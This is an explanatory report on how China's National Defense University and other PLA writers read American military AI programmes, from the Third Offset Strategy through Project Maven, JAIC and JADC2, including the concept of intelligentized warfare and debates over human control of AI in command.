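# How China's National Defense University has read American military AI, from the Third Offset Strategy to JADC2

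## The university, the American programmes and the Chinese vocabulary

The National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing is the highest school of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Its scholars have written about American military AI since November 2014, when the Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain a military lead over China and Russia through new technology. They then studied three later programmes: Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone video; the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was to spread AI across the US military; and Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all services in one network. Chinese officers have treated these programmes sometimes as threats and sometimes as models, and cited them when arguing over how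 China should compete in what the PLA calls "intelligentized" warfare. Most English readers know the Chinese texts only through translators and foreign analysts, so it matters who wrote a passage, where that person worked and how it reached English.

### NDU, its neighbours and its namesakes

The PLA created NDU in 1985 by merging its military, political and logistics academies. The university answers directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body under Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. Wang and Chang, two lieutenant colonels who teach at Taiwan's army staff college, say its students are senior commanders, senior staff officers and researchers in military theory. By their count, more than 95 percent of PLA commanders at corps level and above had trained there, and over 2,000 senior and mid-ranking officers attended each year, along with some thirty civilian leaders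 of provincial or ministerial rank. These figures give an idea of who attends, but they are old. Wang and Chang still describe NDU as an adviser to the PLA's general departments, which Xi abolished in 2016.

Blasko (2026), a retired US Army intelligence officer, describes NDU's permanent faculty as serving officers and uniformed civilian professors, mostly with doctorates, who have little or no recent experience in operational units. *Theory Meets Practice* is based on a front-page article in the PLA's own newspaper. Since 2022 the PLA has sent colonels and more senior officers from the field to teach at NDU for two years at a time. It tried a similar scheme in 2003–04, and by 2009 about 12 percent of the faculty came from operational units, but the scheme lapsed, reportedly because the officers who took the posts did not get promoted. An NDU professor's essay on American command networks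 is therefore more likely to be based on reading than on experience of running a command post.

The PLA Academy of Military Science (AMS) also sits under the CMC, and foreign writers often confuse it with NDU. AMS is a research body whose staff support the CMC on strategy and doctrine and help draft the PLA's combat regulations, while NDU mainly teaches but also does research and gives advice. People move between the two. According to CCAS's *China-Leadership*, a notice from an Indian research group, Xi presented new flags to the restructured AMS and NDU at a ceremony on 19 July 2017, and NDU's new president, Lieutenant General Zheng He, had been president of AMS until then.

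The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) also received a flag that day, as the third institution to do so. It trains engineers and scientists and builds supercomputers, and its English name is so close to NDU's that careless writers swap them in citations. Washington also has a National Defense University, which this report calls the US NDU. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, lists the American university as his employer, but only as "National Defense University". Its press and Beijing's both publish as the National Defense University Press. Taiwan's university, where Wang and Chang are based, has the same name too, and its Chinese name differs from Beijing's only in using traditional characters (國防大學 rather than 国防大学).

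### What an NDU scholar's words are worth

The CMC's strategic guidelines and operational regulations, most of them secret, set out Chinese military policy, as do the defence white papers that the government releases every few years. NDU professors do not make policy by publishing, and some of the university's publications are closer to official policy than others.

NDU's textbooks are the clearest guide to what the university wants senior officers to learn. It issued editions of *Science of Military Strategy* in 2015, 2017 and 2020. A faculty committee writes the book, and the university teaches from it. AMS publishes its own *Science of Military Strategy*, most notably in 2013, and foreign analysts generally give that version more weight because AMS staff help to draft strategy. Because the two books share a title and can disagree, a citation needs both the publisher and the year.

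Specialists argue with each other in journal articles, either in NDU's own journal or in the AMS journal *China Military Science*. These articles carry little authority beyond the author's own standing. The same is true of most of what NDU scholars write in *PLA Daily*, and this is where foreign readers most often go wrong. The newspaper is the organ of the CMC, and its editorials speak for the leadership, but its theory pages print signed essays by individual officers. The editors' approval means that an argument is acceptable, perhaps welcome, and other officers may publish the opposite a month later.

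Books by individual authors are the furthest from official policy. The best-known is *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), in which two air force colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, speculated about war by financial, legal and other non-military means. An American publisher later sold it under a subtitle that called it China's master plan to destroy America, although the book presented the two officers' own ideas. Anyone who uses an NDU essay on AI as evidence of Chinese intentions risks making the same mistake. A sensible test is whether similar language later appears in documents issued by the CMC or the Party.

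### The Third Offset Strategy

The name "Third Offset" refers back to two Cold War strategies. In the early 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces, and from the mid-1970s it relied on precision-guided weapons and stealth for the same purpose. This account comes from *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study that the research organisation RAND wrote for the Pentagon's joint history office. Gentile and colleagues caution that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either offset, so nobody can prove that they worked.

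Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014, but the idea came from his deputy, Robert Work. That autumn Work set up two bodies to push it through the Pentagon, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel and an informal group known as the Breakfast Club. According to Gentile and colleagues, Work wanted new technology, new organisations and concepts for using it, and a change in foreign policy, so that Washington would treat China and Russia as strategic competitors rather than potential partners. The foreign policy change went against official thinking at the time. Work also accepted that commercial firms now led innovation, as the Pentagon had in the Cold War. Many of these firms were in Silicon Valley and had little interest in selling to the military.

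In speeches in late 2015 Work named five areas of technology:

- learning systems that react to events too fast for people, such as cyberattacks or missile salvos
- machines that help a commander decide
- aids to the individual soldier, such as wearable electronics
- teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles
- autonomous weapons that share a network and keep working under cyber and electronic attack

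Americans disagree about whether this list amounted to the strategy. Work complained more than once about people who reduced the Third Offset to AI and autonomy, and Gentile and colleagues found that some of its leaders did not mind which technologies won out as long as each served a concept of operations. Hasik was unconvinced. He pointed to an April 2016 speech in Brussels in which Work talked almost exclusively about autonomous systems and AI, and argued that the Pentagon had done little on the organisational side. He also doubted that AI was a lasting American advantage over China in particular, since both countries could buy from the same commercial industry. A foreign officer reading this debate could find good authority for treating the Third Offset as a technology plan or as a much wider reform.

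The two bodies wound down in 2017, the year Work left office. The label also fell out of use, but Gentile and colleagues trace many of the effort's central ideas into the 2018 National Defense Strategy. They call the effort a success by that measure, but consider it too early to say whether it had offset any Chinese or Russian capability.

### Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

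In 2017, shortly before leaving office, Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Surveillance drones were sending back far more video than analysts could watch, so the team was to produce software to detect, label and track objects in it. After employees protested, Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract.

Maven has grown much larger by late 2026. Around 2022 the Pentagon split the project, mainly between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's new digital and AI office. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, it became a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own budget line, in November 2023. Meanwhile the software company Palantir had built a platform called the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank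 CSIS, describes the original target-recognition software as now one of many data feeds into the Smart System. Users see satellite images, drone detections, troop records and supply data on shared maps. An officer can turn a detection into a target, compare proposed ways of striking it and pass on the order in the same program.

The Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered on 9 March 2026 that it, too, become a program of record, with the transition to finish by the end of September. CSIS cites a figure of 20,000 users for May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol,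 a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September. Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, took place between those two dates. Speaking at the same conference as Mazol, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley runs the office that fields the system, and his figure does not separate out Maven's contribution. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop in April that viewers of Stanley's public demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

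Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that authorised Marines at every echelon of the covered commands could get Maven accounts from 1 October. The Coast Guard added Maven to its modernisation plan in November, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

The Pentagon opened JAIC in 2018 to do across the whole department what Maven was doing for video, by finding uses for AI, supplying shared tools and helping the services adopt them. In February 2022 the Pentagon created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer. By 1 June, Defense News (2022) reported, the new office (CDAO) had absorbed JAIC, the department's chief data officer, its data platform Advana and the Defense Digital Service. Stanley now heads the CDAO, so JAIC's successor runs the Maven Smart System.

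### JADC2

JADC2 began in 2019 in response to a complaint about operations centres. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the problem in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Information arrives on several screens from systems that cannot exchange data, so an analyst turns from one screen to the next and retypes it all into yet another system. Officials call this the "swivel chair". JADC2 was meant to replace it with a network that could carry data from any sensor to any commander and, through the commander, to any weapon. The official name has been CJADC2 since 2023, when the Pentagon added a C for "combined" to include allies.

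JADC2 is a concept for guiding many purchases rather than a single system. Each service pursued its own version: the Air Force its Advanced Battle Management System, the Navy Project Overmatch and the Army Project Convergence. In February 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a first working capability, which Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*, traced to a series of experiments under the CDAO. But in April 2025, six years into the effort, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework for steering investment or measuring progress, and that the services were building largely in isolation. Excessive classification kept commands from sharing data, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of no one working to fix it.

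Since then the Pentagon has moved towards Maven as a common product. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) found that the budget papers request over $2 billion for the programme that funds joint command software, up from planned spending of about $240 million the year before. More than $1.5 billion of it would widen access to the Maven Smart System. In August, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Pentagon leaders had also floated a single programme office to merge Maven with a related data network into one platform for CJADC2. The Army still described CJADC2 as a data-centric framework in June 2026, in Mills and Rosario's *Connecting the battlefield* (2026).

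The date of a Chinese essay matters a good deal. In a 2018 essay, "Maven" refers to a tool for labelling video, but in one from 2026 it refers to the main software of American joint command.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

PLA writers fit all of this into a three-stage scheme. In mechanized warfare (机械化), engines and firepower decide the outcome, so the side with more and better tanks, ships and aircraft has the advantage. Informatized warfare (信息化) depends on information technology and networks. For example, a satellite finds a ship, and a missile battery hundreds of kilometres away receives its position in time to fire. Intelligentized warfare (智能化) is the expected next stage, in which AI is as central as information technology is now. Software would identify the ship in the imagery, propose the weapon and perhaps steer the drones that attack it. Translators also use "informationized"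 and "intelligent" for the second and third terms.

The suffix 化 works like "-ization" in English, so the terms name processes as well as kinds of war. The PLA is going through mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at once. Xi called for faster military intelligentization at the Party congress of October 2017. The 2019 defence white paper said that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon, but acknowledged that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and urgently needed to improve its informatization. In 2020 the Party leadership adopted the formula of developing the three together. The three-stage scheme does not specify how much an army can skip, or whether the country that leads in one stage will necessarily lead in the next.

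Most PLA authors treat the United States as the leader and therefore as the standard for comparison. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and has had to learn modern combat largely by watching other countries' wars. The Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition routed an Iraqi army whose equipment resembled China's own, made the strongest impression. Two years later the Chinese leadership rewrote its strategic guidelines to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. The United States is also the power most likely to intervene if China attacks Taiwan, and PLA texts often call it the "strong enemy" (强敌).

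China's long-range missiles and air defences, which could keep US forces at a distance, were among the main problems that Work wanted the Third Offset to solve. The officers in Beijing who took up Hagel's announcement in 2014 were therefore reading about a strategy that was partly a response to their own military.

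## 2014 to 2016: the Third Offset as trap, bluff or serious challenge

Chinese think tanks and universities began studying the Third Offset Strategy soon after Hagel announced it. Their researchers published hundreds of papers on it in a little over two years, according to an estimate in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy and Possible Chinese Responses* (Fan, 2017), an English-language brief for a University of California research programme. Fan Gaoyue, a retired senior colonel, had been a director and chief specialist at AMS, not NDU. Fan reported that some Chinese authors thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race that would favour the United States, while others called it a hoax to hide American weakness. A third group saw it as a real attempt to strengthen American technological superiority and protect the United States and its allies.

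Fan gave each view one sentence and did not name anyone who held it. Readers have to infer the reasoning behind each view from the rest of the brief and from other writers who made similar points. US Army research offices helped fund the programme, and Fan was writing for Americans, which may have encouraged a reassuring tone.

### Trap, hoax or competition

The trap reading rests on Fan's belief that the second offset had helped bring down the Soviet economy. Some Americans saw the earlier offsets similarly. *The Self Fulfilling Prophecy of High Tech War* (2015), published on the academic international relations blog Duck of Minerva, traced both to a belief that one side can outspend the other in an arms race. If Washington then announces an expensive programme in fields where it already leads, a suspicious reader will conclude that it wants its rivals to exhaust themselves trying to keep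 up. China's best answer would then be to stay out of the race and buy only what it needs.

The argument is weakest on intent. An arms race might well suit the United States without the Pentagon having set out to start one, and Work had a more direct motive in countering China's missiles and air defences. The Soviet parallel is also doubtful, because on Fan's own figures China could afford to race for quite a long time. Fan put China's economy at about two-thirds the size of America's and China's defence budget at no more than 1.5 percent of GDP, against 3.5 percent in the United States.

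Readers who suspected a hoax could point to the American budget. Fan quoted Hagel's warning that sequestration, the automatic spending cuts then in force, could take nearly $1 trillion from defence over ten years. Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at PLA air force colleges, wrote in November 2014 that the strategy would need wide support in Washington to be funded, and that the Americans would struggle to keep a lead because technology now spreads so easily. English readers can find their argument in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”* (Wood 2016), a survey for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. Americans had doubts too. The National Interest's *Why China Should Fear the US Military's Third Offset Strategy* placed the strategy in a long line of Pentagon catchphrases and called it "long on ambition and short on details".

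If the strategy was a bluff, China could carry on with its existing plans and wait to see whether Congress paid for anything. But Wang and Shao described a plan that might fail, which is different from a bluff. A vague plan can also become concrete, as the Pentagon showed when it started Project Maven in 2017.

Fan was closest to the third group. On this account, Washington was anxious about its relative economic decline, a changing world order, a more confident China and a resurgent Russia. It therefore wanted to move the competition into technologies where it had long-term advantages, to offset weapons that could keep its forces at a distance. China would then have to close the most dangerous gaps, though this reading does not specify how many or how fast. The commentator Li Minghai (李明海) later took it much further in *用智能化应对网络空间战*, an opinion article on answering cyber warfare with intelligentization.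 Li argued that the Americans were using AI to set the rules of the next war, and wanted the PLA to overtake them by changing technologies, as a driver overtakes on a bend.

This assumes that the American advantages would last, which is doubtful. If Hasik's doubts about AI were right, China had less to fear from the strategy and more to gain from competing in the same fields.

AI was not yet central to every Chinese account. Fan's list of American technologies includes space launch, undersea vehicles, hypersonic aircraft, missile defence and lasers, but the nearest it comes to AI is "automated unmanned weapon systems" and "smart weapons". Three researchers at an institute of CASIC, a state missile manufacturer, put electronic warfare at the core. According to Wood, they thought Russia's jamming of Ukrainian GPS had pushed the Americans towards more intelligent systems. A Chinese specialist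 in these years could study the Third Offset closely and hardly mention AI, so the NDU authors who concentrated on AI were making a choice.

### Why Fan thought the strategy might fail

Fan thought the first two offsets had worked, but under conditions that no longer held. The Cold War had set two hostile blocs against each other. The United States now faced several vaguer threats, including cyberattacks and non-state groups, and had more cooperative relations with other major powers. The new strategy also targeted two countries instead of one, and Fan described both as partners or, at most, potential adversaries. The American share of world output had fallen from about 34 percent in the Cold War decades to about 23 percent. Fan also saw China's political aims as different from Soviet ones, because China wanted to become a prosperous modern country by 2049, not to dominate the world.

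The remaining difference fits the argument less well. Fan wrote that Soviet science had been roughly level with American science, while China trailed in more than 20 of 33 industrial sectors and was 20 to 30 years behind in semiconductors and system software. A rival that far behind ought to be easier to outpace. Fan claimed only that a different setting might produce a different outcome, and did not show that each change hurt the Americans.

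Fan's better reasons for doubting the strategy are that sequestration might leave the Pentagon unable to pay for it, and that China and Russia had studied the Soviet case and would not "follow the track of the overturned cart", a Chinese expression for repeating someone else's disaster. Fan added that weapons matter in war but do not decide it, and that Washington might get better results for less money by investing in its soldiers' skill and morale. Fan still accepted that the strategy could bring the Pentagon a larger research budget, extend its lead in some areas and deter its rivals.

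Fan advised against a tit-for-tat response, but phrased the advice as a forecast that China would develop the technologies it needed most, use asymmetric methods, and adjust its budget to the threats it faced and its economic growth. The brief names aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare as likely priorities. Fan also lists all four among American strengths, so in practice the recommendation was for a slower and cheaper effort in much the same fields.

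### The NDU authors

Wood's survey mentions two authors whom a reader could mistake for NDU scholars. Ye Jianjun, a professor at the PLA's academy of international relations, dismissed the American initiative as "Cold War thinking" in the journal of a research institute under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Hu Xin published "Hope or Fantasy" in the magazine *Modern Military* in 2014. Wood cites that article in an endnote, without an affiliation or a summary. Nothing there connects Hu with NDU, and the title alone does not show which answer Hu preferred.

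Pang Hongliang and Li Daguang both worked at NDU, according to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military AI for the Center for a New American Security in Washington. Pang was a professor at NDU's Strategic Research Institute. On 28 January 2016, *PLA Daily* published his essay "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". English readers know it mainly through Kania, who cites it to show that PLA researchers were following the Third Offset closely.

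Li Daguang taught in NDU's department of logistics and military technology and had written books on space warfare. "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare" appeared under Li's name on 23 January 2017. Kania cites it for three expected uses of AI: unmanned weapons, help with commanders' decisions, and the extension of human stamina, skill and intellect. All three match items on the list Work gave in his speeches of late 2015. The third is the best evidence of American influence, since an officer thinking about military AI would probably have come up with the first two independently. The essay is less certainly an NDU product, because Kania also lists a *PLA Daily* version with the same date and title that names Zhu Qichao and Wang Jingling as authors ahead of Li.

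Pang went on to write a book on the subject, *Intelligentized Warfare* (智能化战争), which the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences Press published in 2018. *中国のAI 軍事革命（智能化戦争への挑戦）* (Watanabe 渡部, 2025), a Japanese article on China's "military AI revolution", takes its definition of intelligentized warfare from the book. Pang defines it as integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space, across the electromagnetic spectrum, in cyberspace and in the cognitive domain, meaning people's perceptions and judgement. Forces use intelligentized weapons and methods suited to them, all based on the Internet of Things, a network of physical devices that exchange data. Pang's concept therefore builds on the networks of informatized warfare. At least as translated from Chinese into Japanese and then into English, the definition does not obviously draw on the Third Offset.

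### Deep Green as a model

The NDU professor who made the most practical use of an American example was Major General Hu Xiaofeng, the chief engineer of China's computer wargame programme. According to Kania, he had studied AI as a visiting scholar at the University of California in the late 1980s and later directed NDU's Simulation Training Center. The programme that interested him was Deep Green, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had run in the 2000s. John Surdu and Kevin Kittka described it in a 2008 conference paper. It was meant to work roughly as follows:

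1. The commander sketches a plan on a digital map and explains it aloud. Software turns the sketch and the speech into a detailed course of action and asks about anything unclear.
2. The staff and the software add other options for their own side and for the enemy.
3. A fast combat simulator plays these options against each other. Wherever events could go more than one way it splits the story, and so builds a tree of possible futures with an estimate of how likely each one is.
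4. Once the operation starts, another program compares reports from the field with the tree. It drops the futures that events have ruled out and revises the odds of the rest.
5. If the battle is heading for a branch where the commander has no good option, the program warns the staff to prepare one. The commander sees the likely results of each choice before deciding.

Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river by one of two bridges. An ordinary staff might not plan for losing that bridge until the enemy had destroyed it. DARPA's Deep Green was supposed to detect when that loss was becoming likely and prompt the staff to plan a crossing by the other bridge in advance. The contractor SIFT had completed at least the first phase, according to a caption in *数字化*, an earlier essay by Kania in The Strategy Bridge.

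Chinese researchers were studying Deep Green before the Third Offset began. *Analysis and Inspiration to Intelligent Command and Control* (Li 2018), a conference paper that draws lessons from Deep Green and two later American systems, cites two Chinese papers on Deep Green from 2013. One reviewed its key technologies, and the other considered its effect on command and control. Li also cites an early 2016 article by Hu Xiaofeng and a co-author on what Deep Green implied for the future of decision-support systems. Hu discussed Deep Green again that July in a lecture on the difficulty of making command systems intelligent. Kania describes the lecture as an extensive analysis of the programme.

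Between Hu Xiaofeng's article and his lecture, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In *AlphaGo and Beyond*, Kania (2017) explains that it used one set of neural networks to choose moves and another to judge positions. It learned from human games and from playing against itself. Deep Green had needed similar abilities, to propose options and judge the futures they led to. Later in 2016, another Chinese author, Jin Xin, published an article on the lessons of both systems.

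Hu Xiaofeng responded by bringing AI into the PLA's wargames. Kania reports that he wanted to make them more realistic and create an artificial "Blue Force", the PLA's name for the side that plays the enemy. An opponent that invents its own tactics would be valuable to an army without recent combat experience. In September 2017, NDU's Joint Operations College hosted a contest in which an AI system called CASIA-Prophet beat teams of human players seven to one. In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, a later article in Taiwan's navy journal, Chang Chih-wei (張志威) still lists a "Prophet" among the AI decision systems behind the PLA's wargaming.

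Success in a game does not carry over easily to command in war. Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, while a commander has to guess at much of what the enemy is doing. Kania notes that PLA researchers complained of lacking the operational data to train such systems.

In July 2016, Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya published an article in *China Military Science* on the challenges to command as the intelligentized era approached. Kania cites it briefly for the view that faster combat may make commanders rely more on AI for their decisions. Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, had gone further in March. He expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people could no longer keep up with combat. Commanders would then keep ultimate authority but stop taking part in each decision. Work and his colleagues had put more weight on human intuition, with people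 and machines working as a team, so some Chinese officers were already departing from the American model.

### What did the Third Offset add?

Kania gives two accounts of what shaped the PLA's early ideas about AI. One is that the PLA was influenced by its careful study of American initiatives, especially the Third Offset. The other is that the greatest influence was "not war but rather … a game". The dates help to distinguish these two influences.

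Neither can explain where Pang's interest came from, because he had published a book on the subject in the early 2000s. The state had been funding AI research since the 1980s, and Liu Zhong's team at NUDT had worked on more intelligent command software since 2006. Kania sees American influence in the way PLA theorists distinguish between a human "in the loop", who makes each decision, and a human "on the loop", who only supervises. But the article she cites appeared in an NUDT journal in 2010. Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset* makes a similar mistake by including an August 2010 article on quantum communication in a collection on Chinese responses to the strategy.

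AlphaGo had a more visible effect on Chinese military institutions than the Third Offset did. By early April 2016, less than a month after the match, the editors of *China Military Science* had summarised a workshop on what it meant for military command, with participants from AMS, NDU and NUDT. In August the CMC's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo in the Party's theoretical journal when it called for AI in operational planning and command. That text is much more authoritative than a professor's essay. For the influence of the Third Offset, Kania relies on Pang's essay and Wood's survey, neither of which is a statement of the CMC's views. Watanabe cautions that the PLA presented military AI optimistically in those years, and that foreign researchers, including Kania, picked up some of that enthusiasm.

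Yet Pang's essay came out six weeks before the AlphaGo match, so the match cannot have prompted it. Work's speeches could have, since they had appeared only weeks or months before the essay. The Third Offset most likely made his old argument more urgent, because Pang could now say that the world's strongest military was putting money and senior officials behind the change he had long predicted. Kania also reports fear within the PLA of a "technological surprise attack" if it failed to keep pace with American innovation. She finds that Chinese writers took many of their terms for human-machine cooperation from American texts, often without defining them clearly.

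By the time Li Daguang's essay appeared in January 2017, Chinese authors could draw on both examples, which were partly connected. An American company owned the laboratory that built AlphaGo, and Kania treats the program's victory as a display of American strength in AI. The PLA's discussion of the match was also partly about the United States. Kania cites the April workshop summary for the PLA's fear of falling a technological generation behind the US military.

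## 2017 to 2020: Project Maven, the Joint AI Center and the case for competing

Robert Work founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017), he admitted that the Pentagon had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and wrote that it had to "move much faster" to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Chinese officers who feared falling a technological generation behind could now study an American programme as well as speeches.

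### Chinese readings of Maven and JAIC

A search found no NDU texts about Project Maven or the JAIC. Some may well exist, given how closely NDU scholars had followed the Third Offset. Without them, we can only guess what the university thought either programme proved. The nearest evidence comes from other PLA authors, Chinese civilians and foreign analysts.

The Chinese phrase "algorithmic warfare" (算法战) looks borrowed from Maven's official name. The Washington think tank CSBA, in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, calls it "an interesting parallel" to Work's wording. But the Chinese theorists CSBA describes use the phrase to mean combat that depends on people and machines working together, while Maven's first task was to find objects in drone video. The theorists may have borrowed the phrase without copying the programme, or come up with it independently.

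Maven depended on outside expertise. At an industry day in Maryland in October 2017, its managers looked for partners among companies, universities and national laboratories, as Pellerin reported in *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. China had a similar policy, "military-civil fusion", for moving technology between civilian and military users. Kania, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, traces it to China's history of mobilising resources and its close study of American defence innovation. By January 2018 the search company Baidu and an institute of CETC, a state electronics group, had set up a joint laboratory for command systems, and Tsinghua University was building a military AI laboratory with CMC support. Kania does not link either laboratory to Maven.

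Chinese authors also worried about how much work it takes to prepare data. An American article that Taiwan's defence ministry translated in 2018, *資料驅動時代下的情報作為*, calls the glut of data behind Maven a "success catastrophe". An essay in *PLA Daily* (解放军报) on 11 February 2020 proposed that machines do most of the work of cleaning data and recognising patterns, with people only assisting. The essay's passage on data does not mention an American programme, and any army with too many sensors would have the same problem.

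Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, described the project as a "pathfinder" for the whole department (quoted in Allen 2017, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). The Pentagon then created a central AI office, JAIC, in 2018. Kania reports that the CMC's science and technology commission was leading Chinese military innovation and that the CMC's equipment department had created a group of AI experts, but she does not present either as a copy of JAIC. Two civilian scholars in Shanghai, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, later wrote in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (2024) that they expected the Pentagon's changes to its AI organisation to push other countries into similar ones and to sharpen competition between the great powers.

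### Li Minghai's algorithm game

Li Minghai, an NDU officer, wanted the PLA to overtake the Americans on a bend. His 2018 opinion article identifies him as deputy director of the university's centre for war and crisis response training. On 15 January 2019 *PLA Daily* published his essay on how the "winning mechanism" of war was changing, and a second article followed in the magazine *Qianxian*. The fullest foreign account is *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* by Howard Wang and John Dotson (2019), written for the Jamestown Foundation and available in a Taiwanese translation. An earlier Jamestown piece, *A Smarter Battlefield?*, calls Li an analyst from *PLA Daily*, so its readers would not have known the idea came from NDU.

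Li argued that war was moving from "systems confrontation", in which whole networks of sensors and weapons fight each other, to an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), in which the side with the better software wins. The scheme has several parts:

- Algorithms turn masses of sensor data into a picture of the battlefield before the data go stale.
- They forecast what the enemy will do and suggest the best way to fight.
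- Quantum computers, if they become practical, rework the plans as the enemy changes course.
- A "cloud brain" links scattered units and helps to command them. If a cyberattack damages the network, it reconfigures itself.
- Unmanned weapons, often in swarms, do much of the fighting.

Suppose two fleets each detect a hundred objects, most of them decoys. One fleet's software picks out the real ships in a minute and the other's takes ten. The faster fleet can move and fire before the slower one has a plan, so the slower fleet's plan will be out of date by the time it is ready. Li hoped that an advantage like this could decide a war before the fighting began.

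In *PLA Daily* on 7 May 2020, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang warned against using computer simulations to forecast the results of battles. The newspaper did not print their affiliations. They wrote that combat is so random that even the average of many runs may be far from the actual result, and that better models cannot remove this error. They wanted officers to use simulations to understand a problem, and wanted people to intervene more while the simulations ran.

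PLA authors also disagreed about how much to let machines decide. According to Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, Li thought neural networks might eventually make strategic decisions with no human involvement. Yuan Yun and two co-authors at AMS were more cautious. They would let AI command fast tactical actions such as missile defence and do some campaign planning, but people would still decide whether to start or end combat and whether to use weapons of mass casualties.

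Wang and Dotson connect the algorithm game with an older PLA idea called "war control". In the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, AMS defined this as the ability to regulate the intensity and scope of fighting so that it serves national policy. A war must not threaten the state's survival, cause crises at home and abroad at once, fundamentally damage the economy or derail national development. Within those limits, PLA theorists thought China could escalate safely to get what it wanted. Commanders would direct their own forces and narrow the enemy's choices by attacking its weapons and information systems. Li's software might help by estimating, for example, whether jamming a rival's satellites would make the rival back down or provoke it to bomb an air base.

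Wang and Dotson drew this connection themselves, and they point out that Li's ideas had not entered formal PLA doctrine. This kind of control also requires reading the enemy's intentions accurately while the enemy is trying to do the same. In the translation in The Washington Times (2019), which dates the essay to 19 January, Li expected earlier warning and faster decisions to produce the effect of "launching pre-emptive attacks". This is a further problem, because a rival that expects China to strike first has a reason to strike sooner.

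Little in the scheme seems to come from American practice. Wang and Dotson trace its name to algorithmic game theory, an academic field that combines computer science with the study of strategic choice. Li's definition of intelligentized warfare, in Iida's translation, is almost the same as the one Pang Hongliang gave in his 2018 book. Li's example of robots in combat was a Russian operation in Syria. Iida also cites a 2018 article from the missile manufacturer CASIC on the "game of algorithms", but the Chinese there is 算法致胜, literally "winning by algorithms", which is similar to Li's phrase but not the same.

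Li gave the United States more weight when explaining why China should hurry. In the 2018 article he called the US military the "front-runner" (领跑者) in intelligentized war. He saw American warfare progressing from networks to data to knowledge. He also quoted a 2016 American planning guide on the difficulty of bringing experts from many fields into joint operations.

### Official adoption

In July 2017, three months after Work's memo, the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kania thinks Chinese leaders were reacting partly to AlphaGo and partly to the first steps towards an American national AI strategy in 2016, both of which were civilian. In his speech to the Party congress that October, Xi called for efforts to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Kania regards this as official endorsement of the use of AI for military power.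 After the speech, every PLA institution had to address what had been one line of argument among officers.

The commitment was still limited. The same congress set targets of basically completing mechanization by 2020 and modernizing the armed forces by 2035. Under the 2015 defence white paper, the PLA was to prepare for "informatized local wars". Iida points out that the 2019 white paper added intelligentized warfare as a prospect, but the PLA's official task was still to prepare for informatized warfare. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study of Chinese articles for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) concluded that the PLA had yet to agree on AI's basic attributes. In October 2020, Hsieh Yu-lin (謝游麟) judged in Taiwan's air force journal that the PLA was still observing and experimenting.

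NDU published its new *Science of Military Strategy* in 2020. Mayer's short article *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) calls the book a "decisive doctrinal turn" that made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. In Mayer's reading, the book ties military AI to the Party's absolute leadership and treats the technology as a way to speed up centralised decisions without giving junior commanders more freedom.

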